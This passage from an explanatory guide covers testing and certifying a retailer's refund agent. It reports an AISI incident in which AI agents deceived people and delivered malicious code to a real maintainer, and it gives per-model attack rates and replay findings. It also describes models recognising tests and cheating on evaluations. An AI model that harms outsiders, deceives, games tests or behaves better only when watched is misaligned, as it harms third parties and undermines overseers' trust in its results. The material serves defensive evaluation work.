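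The route to the internet was open, so the agent had not broken out of anything. The developer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given those settings. His view seems a little too relaxed, since nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone and the institute's specialists hadn't expected it. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

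Part of the cause was a mistake in the test instructions, which in some runs led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards methods that break the rules, but some agents misbehaved even when the instructions were correct. The retailer can test for this by deliberately including complaints that the agent can't resolve within its rules and checking that the agent passes them to staff.

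The incident also shows why small samples are a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the share for Mythos 5 as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. A tester who had looked at only three of those runs would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. So neither the 21% nor any margin of error around it is a reliable estimate for another setting.

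### What the replays found

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They added evidence to the agent's summary of its earlier work that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. Another program simulated every tool, so nothing reached the internet. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

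After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This is another reason for auditors not to accept an interview with the model as evidence.

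Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the behaviour was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
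| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might do worse where attacking is easier. These reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour, and many transcripts contained more than one.

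### Agents that recognise a test

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are just better at recognising a test.

A model's suspicions about a test can distort the results in either direction. If it believes its surroundings are fake, it may take harmful actions that it would avoid in real use, and the test will overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. A test may also understate the danger, because a model that believes its behaviour is being tested may behave better than usual.

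The refund agent has a narrower job, but its test copy may still be recognizable as a test. Customers called "Test User 1" and orders that all cost exactly $100 are obvious clues. The retailer can use real past emails with the personal details changed, keep the tools' response times realistic and plant some test cases in the live queue, as it does for its reviewers. It can also ask the model, at the end of each case in a sample, what the task was for. If the model labels most of the test cases as tests but few of the live ones, a clean test result is weaker evidence.

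An agent can also get a good score by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. The refund agent could cheat by finding the file with the expected answers, so the tester should keep that file outside the agent's environment and judge the result from the fake payment service's records.

Tests are most realistic when they use real services, but this makes them harder to isolate. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

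Australian guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and a tested emergency shutdown, and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It covers tests of agents for cyber security work, which are more dangerous than anything the retailer does, but the advice still applies on a smaller scale. The retailer's test copy should have no working payment credential, no route to the internet, and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the test environment. If a fake service fails, the agent should get an error instead of being connected to the real service.

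### What each kind of proof is worth

The retailer can offer the payment company several kinds of proof. They differ mainly in whether anybody has to watch the agent work.

| Route | Who checks | What it shows about behaviour | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The supplier | Only what the attached test results show | No fixed period |
| OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard | The supplier or a tester it hires | Whether particular safeguards exist and work | No fixed period |
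| ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside certification body | Very little about any one agent | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
| AIUC-1 | Outside auditors and testers | How one agent performed under attack and in other tests | 12 months, with new tests every three |
| EU conformity assessment | Usually the provider itself | Whether one high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | Until a substantial modification; an outside body's certificate also expires |

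A self-declaration costs little and can be honest, but its value depends on how detailed it is. The payment company can't check the claim "Our agent is secure", whereas a declaration that includes the test cases, all the results and the version number would let it repeat part of the test. The customer can also cite a signed declaration in a dispute.

OWASP's standard makes declarations easier to compare because everyone works from the same list of requirements. Its three levels reflect how much protection a system needs, not how often it fails, so an agent verified at level 3 may still make more bad refunds than one verified at level 1. The middle level seems a sensible target for an agent that moves money. The retailer should name the level and say who checked the agent, since OWASP doesn't certify products. Any requirement on the model's conduct has to be tested with the repeated trials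 described above.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor works mainly from records and interviews with staff. The auditor might confirm that the retailer has a procedure for testing agents, that somebody followed it in March and that a manager dealt with the failures. These checks matter because a company without such a procedure is unlikely to keep any agent safe for long. But the auditor can finish the audit without testing the refund agent, so the retailer could keep its certificate even if every attack in the table succeeded.

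AIUC-1 comes closer to what the payment company wants. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that offers insurance for agents, launched it in 2025 as a standard specifically for agents. At launch, it combined a yearly audit with outside technical tests at least every three months, including attempts to manipulate the agent and tests of its tool calls. An insurer has good reason to want honest tests because it pays for failures, but it also has a reason to certify many customers. The payment company should therefore ask for the test report, including the number of trials and the attackers' effort, rather than rely on the certificate alone.

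The AI Act makes conformity assessment a legal requirement, but this would cover the retailer's software for sorting job applications and probably not the refund agent. Under the Act's original text, the provider of such software assesses it internally. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems. The provider has to prepare technical documentation, including test results, and declare that the system conforms, so a false declaration has legal consequences. However, the customer's evidence comes from the company that sells the product.

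In most of these arrangements the supplier pays whoever checks it and can look for a more lenient checker next time. The payment company can reduce this problem by choosing the tester itself or by running a few dozen surprise cases of its own.

### How long proof stays good

A three-year certificate can make sense for an organisation's procedures, because they change slowly and auditors review them every year. But test results apply only to one configuration of one agent, so they stop being valid when that configuration changes.

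Test results can also go out of date when the agent hasn't changed. The success rate of attacks on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model rose from 11% to 81% because the attackers had learned more about it. Results for ordinary complaints might reasonably last a year if drift monitoring finds nothing, but results for attacks should expire much sooner. A three-month limit is a judgement and isn't derived from data, but it matches the interval in AIUC-1 and is short enough for retests to include most newly published attacks.

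A useful certificate for the refund agent would fit on one page. The figures here are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Configuration 14 of the refund agent, for automatic refunds of up to $50 |
| Ordinary complaints | 3,000 different cases with no wrong payment, which supports a failure rate below 0.1% |
| Attacks | 40 hours by two outside testers who knew the agent's instructions; six improper requests by the model and no wrong payment |
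| Approvals | Reviewers caught 84 of 100 planted refunds |
| Emergency stop | Payments stopped five minutes after the first bad refund, in an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. |
| Earlier runs | Configuration 13 failed, with five wrong payments in 3,000 cases |
| Expiry | Attack results after three months, everything else after 12, and all of it if the configuration number changes |

The scaffold already attaches the configuration number to every case. If the retailer sends the number with each refund, the payment company's software can compare it with the certificate and hold automatic refunds from any untested configuration.
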